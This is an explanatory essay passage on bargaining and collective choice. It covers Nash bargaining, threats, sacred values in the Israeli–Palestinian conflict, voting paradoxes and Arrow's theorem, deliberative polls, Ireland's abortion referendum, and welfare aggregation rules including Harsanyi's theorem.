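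Suppose the seller of a piano would accept £300. By claiming to need £450, the seller risks losing the sale but gets a better price if it goes through. One way to remove the temptation to exaggerate is to charge the buyer whatever the seller says the piano is worth, and pay the seller whatever the buyer says it is worth. Neither can then gain by lying, because neither person's statement affects their own price. But if the seller says £300 and the buyer says £500, the buyer pays £300 and the seller receives £500. Somebody else has to supply the missing £200, which equals the whole gain from the trade.

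Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for the piano are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The best procedure that needs no outside money produces a sale only when the buyer values the piano at least £250 more than the seller does. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile sales but only about 16% of the total gain, because the missed sales are the least valuable.

Larsen estimates that private information alone would have cost traders at the car auctions only $9–59 per negotiation if they had used the best possible procedure. Their actual results fell short of that procedure by a further $377–1,123 for cars that dealers sold and $223–834 for cars from large companies, so most of the loss must have another cause. The traders may have misread each other's offers, or taking turns to make offers may be a poor way to bargain. The best possible procedure may also be unrealistic,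 since it requires everyone to know how values vary across buyers and sellers.

### Unequal alternatives

A better disagreement point helps in practice, as it helped Maya. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* reports that eBay users with better alternatives got better results, and the same is true in the theoretical solutions. Suppose a friend offers Ann the use of another cottage if her talks with Ben fail, so that failing to agree is now worth 7 points to her. Nash's solution gives her the inherited cottage and a quarter of the orchard, for 8.5 points to Ben's 5.25. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives her even more, about 8.8 to Ben's 4.3. Neither solution depends on how Ann got her advantage.

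The same feature appears in a study of a real conflict. For *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in spring 2022. The possible peace deals in the survey covered eight issues, such as settlements, water and access to holy sites. On each issue, a deal either kept the present arrangement or made one specified change, which gives 2⁸ = 256 deals. Each person ranked eight of these deals, then placed the status quo in the ranking.

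Cavatorta and colleagues used these rankings to estimate how much each people valued each change on average, then added up the values of the changes in each deal. By this measure, both peoples preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. That is a surprisingly large number for a conflict that many regard as hopeless, although a large minority could still reject a deal that their people prefer on average.

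The deal closest to Nash's solution would have changed four things. Palestinians would recognise Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, people and goods could move freely, anyone could visit the holy sites, and both sides would release some prisoners. Israelis wanted recognition more than any other change. Palestinians most wanted a freeze on settlement building, but under this deal building would continue and there would be no Palestinian state.

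Among Palestinians, 41% ranked the status quo last, while 25% of Israelis ranked it first. Nash's solution measures each side's gain relative to the status quo, so it can recommend a deal that leaves much of an unequal situation in place. Someone who thinks the starting point is unjust has no reason to think the result is just, even if both sides would accept it.

Violence also reduced the room for agreement. Among Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew a victim, only 23 deals were acceptable to both sides, compared with 99 among other Israelis. (Cavatorta and colleagues give the lower figure as 29 in their conclusion.) The survey predates Hamas's attack of October 2023 and the war that followed, so opinions may have changed a great deal.

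### Threats

Ann can also strengthen her position by threatening to make Ben worse off if he rejects her terms, for example by burning down his workshop. If she did it, Ben would be left with −35 points and Ann, who would face arrest, with −1. With this threat in place, Nash's solution gives her the cottage and three quarters of the orchard, for 9.5 points to Ben's 1.75. Ben does much better under this deal than if he lost his workshop, but compared with the swap, he has lost most of the orchard and received nothing for it.

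A trade and a ransom can both leave each side better off than if they hadn't agreed. But in the ransom, Ben would have been better off if Ann had never made the threat, whereas in the trade, Paul loses nothing when Victoria offers to give to charity.

In Nash's 1953 theory, each side chooses a threat in advance and has to carry it out if the talks fail. Real threats are often less convincing. Once the talks had failed, Ann would lose a point and gain nothing by burning the workshop, so Ben might not believe her threat. He would have more reason to worry if she had a reputation for revenge. Laws against arson and blackmail help by penalizing people for carrying out such threats, and sometimes for making them.

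Moral trade could encourage a milder form of blackmail. Ord points out that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. But he doubts this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. That reply is less convincing for outright threats, since a blackmailer doesn't need to wait for an offer before threatening to hurt animals that someone else cares about.

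### Things people refuse to price

So far, everyone has been willing to give up some of one thing for enough of another. Suppose instead that the siblings' mother is buried in the orchard, and Ann thinks giving it up would be a betrayal. If Ben offers her £50,000 for the orchard, she may be angrier than if he had offered nothing.

Psychologists call a value sacred if a person refuses to trade it for material benefits. Scientific American reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls offers like Ben's "taboo trade-offs", because people react to them with anger and disgust. In early experiments, mostly with North American students and made-up situations, people often gave up their supposedly sacred values quite easily. Some researchers concluded that the values were only "pseudosacred".

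In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this on people with much more at stake. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed people as absolutists if they rejected any trade on the issues surveyed, however much it would benefit their own people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

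Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In the first version for refugees, for example, Palestinians would get a state in the West Bank and Gaza but give up their right to return to their former homes in Israel. The second added a billion dollars a year for a hundred years from the United States and the European Union. The third included no money, but Israel would give up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

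Among settlers and students who were not absolutists, the material benefits reduced anger and support for violence, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists in all three groups, the benefits increased both. Symbolic concessions reduced both among absolutists, even though they did not make people more confident that the deal would work. The concessions roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust at the deal, and the odds that a refugee would report joy on hearing of a suicide attack.

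Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, took a similar position in a 2006 interview. He told the researchers that if Israel apologised for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which draws on surveys and interviews with leaders, suggests several ways of presenting such values so that talks can progress.

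If the backfire effect is real, a generous offer can make a war harder to end. But the 2007 experiment measured immediate reactions to imaginary deals, and most of the later evidence comes from the same group of researchers. In *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, Sheikh, Ginges and Atran report from further studies with Palestinians that material incentives often backfire. In an article for the Library of Social Science (2016), Atran adds that he and his colleagues have found the effect in work that also included Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. *What Sustains Wars* also draws on its own authors' research when it warns against trying to buy off committed fighters. Independent replications of the 2007 experiment are hard to find.

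Other findings suggest that the effect does not extend to everyone in a conflict. Cavatorta and colleagues cite research in Cyprus in which direct benefits, such as compensation, increased support for a peace agreement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots. In their own method, they assume that people will accept a loss on one issue for a gain on another, which absolutists refuse to do, so agreement may look easier than it is. However, all 55 deals that both peoples preferred included recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation-state. Recognition involves no change of borders or payment, so its importance to Israelis fits what Ginges and colleagues found about symbolic concessions.

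Ann and Ben might still reach a deal over the grave. Ben could keep the orchard but fence off the grave, promise never to sell that corner, and let Ann visit whenever she likes. But if both of them regard the whole orchard as sacred, neither can give up any of it without a sense of betrayal, and dividing the trees will not help.

### Compromises that should not be made

Some deals are wrong even if both sides want them. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), admires compromise and thinks people should often accept an unjust settlement for the sake of peace. But he holds that nobody should make what he calls a rotten compromise, even to prevent a war. A rotten compromise is an agreement that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, which he defines as a regime of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human beings.

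A bargain is not rotten just because it is bad or unfair to the weaker party. The deal that left Ben with a quarter of the orchard was extortion, but it wasn't rotten, because it set up no regime. Margalit's examples of rotten compromises include those over slavery in the American Constitution and the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He objects to Munich mainly because of who Hitler was, since he doesn't think giving up territory for peace is rotten in itself.

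Bargaining theory can't identify these cases because it leaves out anyone who is not a party to the deal, as it left out Lena. Enslaved people took no part in negotiating the Constitution, and the Czechoslovak government took no part in the negotiations at Munich.

Margalit's rule may be too strict. A delegate who hated slavery might have argued that, without a compromise, the southern states would have formed their own country and kept their slaves anyway. If refusing a deal helps none of its victims and also starts a war, people who judge actions by their results will see little reason to refuse. Margalit would answer that some agreements make people accomplices in cruelty. Besides leaving slavery alone where it already existed, the Constitution required free states to hand back people who had escaped.

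## What voting, deliberation and shared rules achieve

Ann and Ben can each turn down a deal. A country can't give every citizen that power, because one refusal would block a new law and leave everyone under the old one, even those who disliked it. Large groups usually vote instead, which lets them reach decisions that some members oppose. They may also talk first, and leave some questions for people to answer separately.

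### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose a former pupil leaves Park Road some money, and three school governors have to decide what to buy.

| Governor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Library | Garden | Minibus |
| Owen | Garden | Minibus | Library |
| Sofia | Minibus | Library | Garden |

Priya and Sofia prefer the library to the garden, Priya and Owen prefer the garden to the minibus, and Owen and Sofia prefer the minibus to the library. Each governor's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever the governors buy, two of the three would rather have bought something else. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

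The chair can exploit a cycle by choosing the order of the votes. If the governors first vote between the library and the garden, the library wins and then loses to the minibus. If they start with the garden and the minibus, the garden wins and then loses to the library. The option introduced last always wins, so the chair can get any of the three without changing anyone's mind.

Even when there is no cycle, two reasonable rules can produce different winners. Suppose five parents are choosing a school trip. Three rank the zoo first, the museum second and the beach last. The other two rank the museum first, the beach second and the zoo last. The zoo beats each alternative by three votes to two. The Borda count, proposed by the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Under this rule the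 museum wins with seven points, against six for the zoo and two for the beach.

| Trip | Points from the three parents | Points from the two parents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Museum | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Beach | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

The museum wins by this count, although most of the parents prefer the zoo. Nobody ranks the museum last, so it looks more like a compromise. The ballots don't show how strongly the three zoo supporters prefer the zoo to the museum.

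The museum's victory also depends on which options are counted and on whether parents vote sincerely. If the coach company refuses to drive to the beach and the parents recount with only the zoo and the museum, the zoo wins by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about either. With all three options, the zoo's supporters could also win by pretending to like the museum least, which would give the zoo 6 points, the beach 5 and the museum 4.

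### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could avoid all such problems. His theorem concerns procedures that turn people's rankings, which may include ties, into one collective ranking. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no procedure can meet all five of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
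- It always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no "dictator", meaning a person whose preference between two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

Majority voting does not give the governors a consistent ranking. The Borda count always gives one, but it lets the beach affect the choice between the zoo and the museum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), some writers follow the political scientist William Riker and conclude that government by "the will of the people" is incoherent. Others reply that nobody should demand all five conditions.

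One way out is to give up the demand that the procedure work for every possible set of rankings. Suppose the governors are choosing whether school should start at 8, 9 or 10 o'clock. Each has a favourite time and likes the others less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting then never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourite times. The governors can want different times, but they must see the options as lying along the same line. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2014) explains that no such line exists for the library, the garden and the minibus.

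Voters can also supply more information than a ranking. Arrow considered only procedures that use rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If the parents could score each trip on a scale that meant the same for all of them, adding the scores would give a consistent ranking, and the theorem wouldn't apply. But asking everyone for a score out of 10 doesn't create a common scale, just as it didn't for Maya and Tom.

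### Why no voting rule always rewards honesty

A group often needs only a winner, not a full ranking. *Strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities* sets out a theorem about such choices, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. Suppose a rule uses people's rankings to choose exactly one winner from at least three options, and any of the options can win. If nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

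The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options. In a simple majority vote, someone who prefers the zoo to the museum can't help the zoo by voting for the museum. It also doesn't apply if the rule only has to handle single-peaked preferences. If the governors adopt the median start time, a governor who wants 8 o'clock can't bring the result closer to 8 by asking for 6 or any other time, and might move it further away.

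Lotteries are another exception. If the parents put their ballots in a hat and follow whichever one they draw, nobody has a reason to lie. The zoo has a 60% chance and the museum 40%. But an option that everyone ranked second would never win, even if they could all accept it. In 1977, Gibbard showed that few other lotteries remove the reason to lie. Apart from letting one voter's ballot decide, the main one is to draw two options at random and vote between them.

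Ratings avoid Arrow's theorem but not strategic voting. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* describes a broader result that covers every voting method that doesn't involve chance, whatever voters write on their ballots. Under any such method, either one person can impose the outcome, at most two outcomes are possible, or the best way to vote sometimes depends on how others vote. Suppose a parent's honest scores are 10 for the zoo, 7 for the museum and 0 for the beach. The parent should score the museum 0 if it is the zoo's main rival, but might do better to score it 10 if the main risk is that the beach will win.

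The theorems mean that a ballot is imperfect evidence of what a voter wants. They don't show that people often gain by lying. To gain, voters usually have to guess how others will vote, and a wrong guess can produce a result they like even less.

### Why losers go along with the result

If the parents choose the zoo by majority vote, two of them go on a trip they ranked last. They may accept the result because their votes counted as much as anyone's, or because they expect the others to accept it when the museum wins a later vote. The vote settles where the children go, but the losing parents can still think the majority chose badly.

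When more is at stake, losers may accept the result because they could win later. The political scientist Adam Przeworski explains elections roughly this way. Suppose each term in opposition is worth 2 points to a party, each term in government is worth 10, and fighting the result would be worth 3 points a term. Over two terms, fighting gives the party 6 points. If it accepts defeat and has an even chance of winning next time, it can expect 2 points now and 6 later, for a total of 8. If it has no chance of winning, accepting defeat gives it only 4. With these numbers, accepting defeat is better for the party only if its chance of winning next time is above one in four.

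People can make that calculation without any goodwill, but many also think they ought to obey a fair vote even when they could get away with ignoring it. A yes-or-no vote also can't produce a majority cycle, because it has only two options. The losers therefore can't complain that a third option would have beaten the winner, unless they object to leaving that option off the ballot.

### A weekend in Dallas

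People may change their minds if they discuss a question before voting on it. The political theorist David Miller suggested that discussion could also make cycles less likely. For example, if the governors came to see their decision as mainly about cost, they might all order the options from cheapest to most expensive, even if they wanted to spend different amounts. Later research found some evidence that discussion has this effect.

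In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes this experiment, called "America in One Room". A research organisation had recruited a random sample, balanced to resemble the country's registered voters. The participants read arguments for and against 47 proposals, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the weekend, each person privately rated every proposal from 0 to 10. A comparison group of 844 voters who didn't attend answered the same questions.

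On 26 of the proposals, most Republicans began on one side and most Democrats on the other, with at least 15% of each party at its own end of the scale. By the end of the weekend, the parties' average ratings had moved closer on 22 of the 26. The comparison group hardly changed.

This usually happened without the two sides meeting in the middle. Both parties turned against admitting fewer refugees, for example. Republican support fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. On economic questions, Democrats often moved more. One proposal would have given every newborn a government bond to spend at 18 on things such as education. Democratic support fell from 62% to 21%, and Republican support fell from 15% to 5%. Some Democrats worried about the national debt, which suggests that new beliefs about costs explain at least part of the change.

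Participants with the most extreme views also moved towards the middle. This was partly inevitable, because a person who starts at 0 can only go up, but they moved more than similar people in the comparison group on all 26 proposals. Warmth towards the other party also increased. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 out of 100, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. These are large changes for one weekend, but both ratings were still low.

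Most of the changes in policy views didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues combined people's answers on the 26 proposals into scores from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. The average score on immigration fell from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend, but was back up to 4.0 ten months later. Relative to the comparison group, the long-term effect on policy views seems to have disappeared. But the participants remained more engaged in politics and voted differently from the comparison group in 2020.

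Fishkin and colleagues argue that a government seeking advice needn't worry if people later return to their earlier views, because it wants to know what they think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable, but a change that fades in ten months is weak evidence that reflection brings people's values together.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room* describes a similar event that the organisers held online in June 2023, about elections, campaign finance and the Supreme Court. The participants talked for 12 hours and were more satisfied with democracy afterwards, according to Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*. If that satisfaction lasts, it might help people accept votes they lose.

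### Ireland's vote on abortion

Unlike the participants in Dallas, members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had to reach a joint decision. The constitution had effectively banned abortion since 1983, when voters added the Eighth Amendment, which gave a fetus a right to life equal to the mother's. In 2016 the government asked 99 citizens and an independent chair to consider changing it. A market research company chose the citizens at random to match the population by sex, age, class and region. Over five weekends they heard from experts, campaigners and people with personal experience of the issue, and discussed it in small groups.

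Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted in secret in April 2017 on the Eighth Amendment, the constitutional rule on abortion. *Fifth Meeting of the Citizens’ Assembly on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution* (2017) records that they rejected keeping it in full by 79 votes to 12 and recommended, by 51 to 38, a new provision that would let parliament make laws on abortion. Later questions depended on earlier answers, but members could discuss and revise the wording, which limited how far the organisers could steer the result.

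The members' views had begun to move in a liberal direction before that final weekend. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) reports surveys of the members, although the organisers didn't let the researchers ask about abortion until the third weekend. By then, 62% of members wanted change, about the same as the share of the public that favoured repeal in a national poll. But only 9% of members wanted to keep the rule, compared with 23% of the public. Farrell and colleagues think some conservatives may have declined to take part because they felt out of step with public opinion. Most of the later movement came from undecided members, and members without a degree were more likely to change their views.

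Parliament then called a referendum, held in May 2018. Official figures in referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018* show 1,429,981 votes for removing the ban and 723,632 against, or 66% to 34%. Turnout was 64%.

The Assembly may have influenced this result less than its admirers believe. Most of the public already favoured repeal while the Assembly was meeting. Voters who knew more about it were more likely to vote yes, but this may be because supporters of repeal followed it more closely. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) draws the more modest lesson that ordinary people can discuss such questions constructively when they have support.

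*Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* (Doyle and Walsh, 2020) covers all 28 constitutional changes that this Assembly and an earlier convention recommended. Only three led to amendments, including those on same-sex marriage and abortion. Doyle and Walsh suggest that recommendations succeeded when the public was already interested and the majority in parliament had no deep objection. Both had served on the Assembly's group of expert advisers.

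### Changed minds or compromise?

The undecided members who came to support legal abortion changed their opinions rather than compromising. The Assembly's final ballot shows signs of both changed opinions and compromise.

On that ballot, 64% of members wanted abortion to be legal without any restriction on the reason. Of these members, 48% chose a limit of 12 weeks of pregnancy, 44% chose 22 weeks, and 8% wanted no limit. As shares of the whole Assembly, about 36% opposed legalising it on those terms, 31% favoured it up to 12 weeks, 28% up to 22 weeks, and 5% without a limit. If all the members were ranked from most restrictive to most permissive, the one in the middle would favour 12 weeks.

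If members' preferences were single-peaked, meaning that each member liked a limit less the further it was from their favourite in either direction, 12 weeks would have beaten any alternative in a head-to-head vote. About seven in ten members had a different favourite, so for many of them the 12-week limit would have been a compromise even if discussion had changed their minds about the ban. Parliament later chose 12 weeks too.

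The referendum combined the two in a similar way. The Independent (2018) quotes the prime minister, Leo Varadkar, as saying that many people voted yes with pride but many others "in sorrowful acceptance, with heavy hearts". Some of these reluctant voters may have come to think abortion was sometimes right. Others may have still thought it wrong but decided that a ban was worse. To distinguish these kinds of change, researchers could ask people privately, before and after a discussion, which law they would choose if the decision were theirs alone and which laws they could accept. A new first choice would show that a person's opinion had changed. If their first choice stayed the same but they could accept more laws, they would have become more willing to compromise.

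### Agreeing on rules for different reasons

People can sometimes agree on a rule even if they never agree on why it is right. The American philosopher John Rawls called one form of this an overlapping consensus, in which supporters of different religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A Baptist might defend religious freedom because forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist because people should run their own lives.

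Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only out of self-interest. Many Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe thought a ruler had a duty to enforce the true religion. If they tolerated each other, it was because neither side could win. Such a truce lasts only as long as the balance of power does. If one side became much stronger, the Baptist and the atheist would still support religious freedom, but the sixteenth-century believers would go back to persecution. Rawls hoped that people who had lived under a truce for long enough might come to value its rules for their own sake.

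People can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people might all want to protect an endangered species, some because they think humans have duties to nature and others because the species might one day yield a medicine. Judges can agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a general theory of rights. The term also covers cases where people endorse an abstract principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires.

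A truce is a compromise, but the agreements that Rawls and Sunstein describe can be a real consensus on a rule among people with different values.

The best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. While diplomats were drafting it, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, asked philosophers and other thinkers around the world for their views on human rights. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that someone was surprised that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

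The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took the same approach. An early version of Article 1 described human beings as "endowed by nature with reason and conscience". Brazil wanted to add that God had created them in his own image. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, replied that the Chinese made up a large share of the world's people and had different ideals from the Christian West. He had not asked the others to adopt Chinese ideals, and he hoped they would show the same restraint. Brazil withdrew its proposal, and the delegates also removed "by nature", so readers can decide for themselves where reason and conscience come from.

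Forty-eight countries voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and none voted against, but eight abstained. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion, although Pakistan's foreign minister quoted the Quran to defend religious freedom. South Africa, which was introducing apartheid, also abstained. So did the Soviet Union and five other communist members, which wanted, among other things, more emphasis on the role of the state.

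The agreement was easier because the Declaration had no legal force and used very general language. Governments took until 1966 to turn it into two treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has never ratified the second. Leaving out the reasons also left hard cases open. The Declaration gives everyone a right to life without explaining when life begins, so people on both sides of the Irish referendum could endorse it. Because they had different reasons for accepting the right, they couldn't use the shared text to settle what the right meant for abortion.

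### Leaving questions unanswered

The delegates agreed partly by not discussing God. Societies can do something similar by leaving decisions to smaller groups or to individuals. Suppose a country has two regions with 100 voters each, and 60 voters in the north and 20 in the south want shops to close on Sundays. A national vote keeps the shops open and disappoints 80 people. If each region decides for itself, the north closes its shops and the south keeps them open, which disappoints 40 northerners and 20 southerners, or 60 people in all. This is one attraction of federalism, which divides power between a national government and regional ones.

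Rights take this further by letting each person decide. Nobody needs a national vote on which religion is true if everyone may choose their own. The arrangement depends on toleration, which means putting up with something you disapprove of and could try to stop. Toleration requires less than agreement, because people can go on thinking their neighbours are wrong.

Respecting people's rights over their private lives can lead to a result that everyone involved likes less than another, because people also care about what their neighbours do. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen illustrated this with two men and a racy novel. The prudish man would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each has the right to choose his own reading,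 the prude leaves the book alone and the other man reads it, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. Defenders of rights can reply that a preference about someone else's private life shouldn't count for much.

Agreeing on which matters are private is harder. Letting each woman decide about abortion looks like toleration to people who think the decision mainly affects her, but like a failure to protect the fetus to people who think it has the same right to life as a child. Ireland's constitution used to contain a partial compromise of the federal kind, which allowed women to travel to countries where abortion was legal. This helped women who had the money and freedom to travel, and opponents of abortion could object that it protected a fetus only if its mother stayed at home.

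Federalism has a similar weakness, because leaving a question to the regions can leave people at the mercy of their local majority, as Black Americans were in the segregated South.

### Who loses under the rules

If the same people lose every vote, the usual reasons for accepting defeat become much weaker. Suppose 60% of a town's voters belong to one group and 40% to another, and each group votes together on everything. The larger group wins every vote and, in Przeworski's terms, the smaller group has no better chance next time. In Northern Ireland, unionists, who were mostly Protestant, controlled the regional parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended it in 1972. Catholics made up about a third of the population and never came close to governing.

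Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement required support from both unionists and nationalists for certain important decisions. This protects each side from the other, but it also lets either side block a change, and disputes have several times left Northern Ireland without a working government. Fishkin and colleagues mention that after a discussion event there, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and open to reason. Such trust may make shared government easier, but it doesn't increase a minority's voting power.

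Critics also complain that rules tend to favour the people who write them. Irish governments asked voters in 1959 and 1968 to replace proportional representation with first-past-the-post, a system that usually favours large parties. The voters refused both times. But they can vote only on amendments that parliament has already passed, so a reform that would weaken the governing majority may never reach them. The people of most of Africa and parts of Asia had no delegates of their own to help write the Universal Declaration, because they were still under colonial rule in 1948.

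Political theorists known as agonists doubt that societies should seek consensus at all. Chantal Mouffe argues that political conflict is permanent and that an apparent consensus usually hides the people it excludes. She wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries rather than enemies, so that they fight hard over ideas but accept each other's right to hold them. Bonnie Honig adds that every political settlement does some people an injustice, so they should remain free to challenge it.

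Critics reply that Mouffe's adversaries already share something important, since she expects them all to accept liberty and equality in some form. Without that shared commitment, it is unclear why an enemy would become an adversary. The agonists' advice is still a useful test of any settlement. About 841,000 people voted for Ireland's abortion ban in 1983. Its opponents kept campaigning and won 35 years later with 1.4 million votes. The rules kept the conflict peaceful and open, but women lived under the ban throughout.

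### What people need to know about each other

Ballots, courts and rights require very little knowledge of anyone's values. An election official can count votes without asking why people cast them, and a voter who lies about their values still gets one vote. A judge doesn't need to know what a defendant values either, which is why Grace agreed with Hanson about law.

People who accept voting, deliberation and shared rules get a decision they can act on, some protection if they lose, and often a chance to reverse the result later, but no assurance that the decision was the best one. A majority that barely cares can outvote a minority that cares a great deal, and a rule can leave out children, foreigners and anyone else without a vote.

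People need to expect that enough others will keep to the rules. Some will do so because they believe in democracy, and others because they fear a civil war. The rules can work with both groups, but they are safer with the believers, who have less reason to abandon them when they think they could win a fight.

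## Is any compromise best overall?

Saying that one compromise is better overall than another requires a rule that accounts for how much each side gains and loses. Several such rules exist, and they lead to different choices even in very simple cases.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) describes a case in which a health department can adopt any of three proposals. Each proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit for three groups of 33 people. The table shows the saving per visit in dollars. Suppose for now that each dollar saved adds one point to anyone's utility.

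| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
| Third | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |

The third proposal is a Pareto improvement on the first, so nobody has a reason to choose the first. The sum rule picks the second proposal, which saves people the most money in total. The product rule and the minimum rule both pick the third.

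### What each rule protects

The sum rule protects people who have a lot at stake, since one large gain can outweigh many small losses. But the rule doesn't take into account who gets the gains. Group A saves only a dollar under the second proposal so that the other two groups can save $101 instead of $51. A fourth proposal that saved one group $1,000 and the others a dollar each would rank above saving everyone $300 under the sum rule.

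The minimum rule, associated with John Rawls, protects whoever would do worst, no matter how much everyone else gives up. Given a choice between savings of $51 for each of three groups and savings of $50, $1,000 and $1,000, it picks the $51. One group gets a dollar more as a result, while the other two get $1,898 less between them.

The product rule weighs proportional changes, so doubling one group's gain makes up for halving another's. Moving from the second proposal to the third multiplies Group A's saving by 51 and roughly halves the other two, so the product rises. The rule therefore strongly protects anyone who would otherwise get almost nothing, but it still ranks savings of $50, $1,000 and $1,000 above $51 each. This protection can greatly reduce the total saving. The rule ranks a saving of $22 for everyone above the second proposal, because 22 × 22 × 22 is 10,648, although the total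 would fall from $203 to $66.

Moore and colleagues explain that economists can treat the three rules as different values of a single parameter that measures aversion to inequality. The parameter is 0 for the sum rule, 1 for the product rule and infinite for the minimum rule. People who disagree about the rules may therefore just differ in how much they dislike inequality.

The product rule has another problem in large populations. If one resident of a city would gain nothing from any proposal, every product is zero and the rule can't rank the proposals. If two residents would each lose something, their negative numbers multiply to a positive one, as if both had gained. The rule works only among options that leave everybody better off than the disagreement point, and a city may have no such options.

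### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that people who accept a few modest assumptions are committed to adding utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the assumptions roughly as follows:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, as Maya did when she compared the 75% chance of a place at Hillcrest with Park Road.
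2. The overall ranking, which says which gambles are better for the group as a whole, also follows expected utility.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

By the theorem, the overall value of an outcome is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an easy proof, which also works for Ann and Ben's inheritance. Ann values the cottage at 8, Ben values the orchard at 7, and each values the whole estate at 10. Suppose a judge has to rank the outcomes, and there are two schemes, each of which uses a coin toss to decide what happens.

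| Scheme | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets the cottage and Ben gets the orchard | Neither gets anything |
| Apart | Ann gets the cottage and Ben gets nothing | Ben gets the orchard and Ann gets nothing |

Under both schemes, Ann has an even chance of the cottage and Ben an even chance of the orchard. Neither sibling minds which scheme the judge uses, so by the third assumption the schemes are equally good overall. Let W(a, b) be the overall value of an outcome worth a to Ann and b to Ben, with W(0, 0) set to 0. By the second assumption, the value of each scheme is the average of its two outcomes' values, so W(8, 7) = W(8, 0) + W(0, 7).

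Suppose Ben gets nothing. Ann finds the cottage exactly as good as an 80% chance of the whole estate, and Ben doesn't care, so the judge must agree with Ann. Therefore W(8, 0) = 0.8 × W(10, 0), and by the same reasoning W(0, 7) = 0.7 × W(0, 10). The value of the swap is then 8 times a fixed weight for Ann plus 7 times a fixed weight for Ben. The same steps work for any numbers.

A person who values equality for its own sake will object to the first step. Under the first scheme, the siblings always end up with similar amounts, while under the second, one sibling always ends up with nothing. Such a person could prefer the first scheme even though neither sibling does, and would then have to reject the third assumption.

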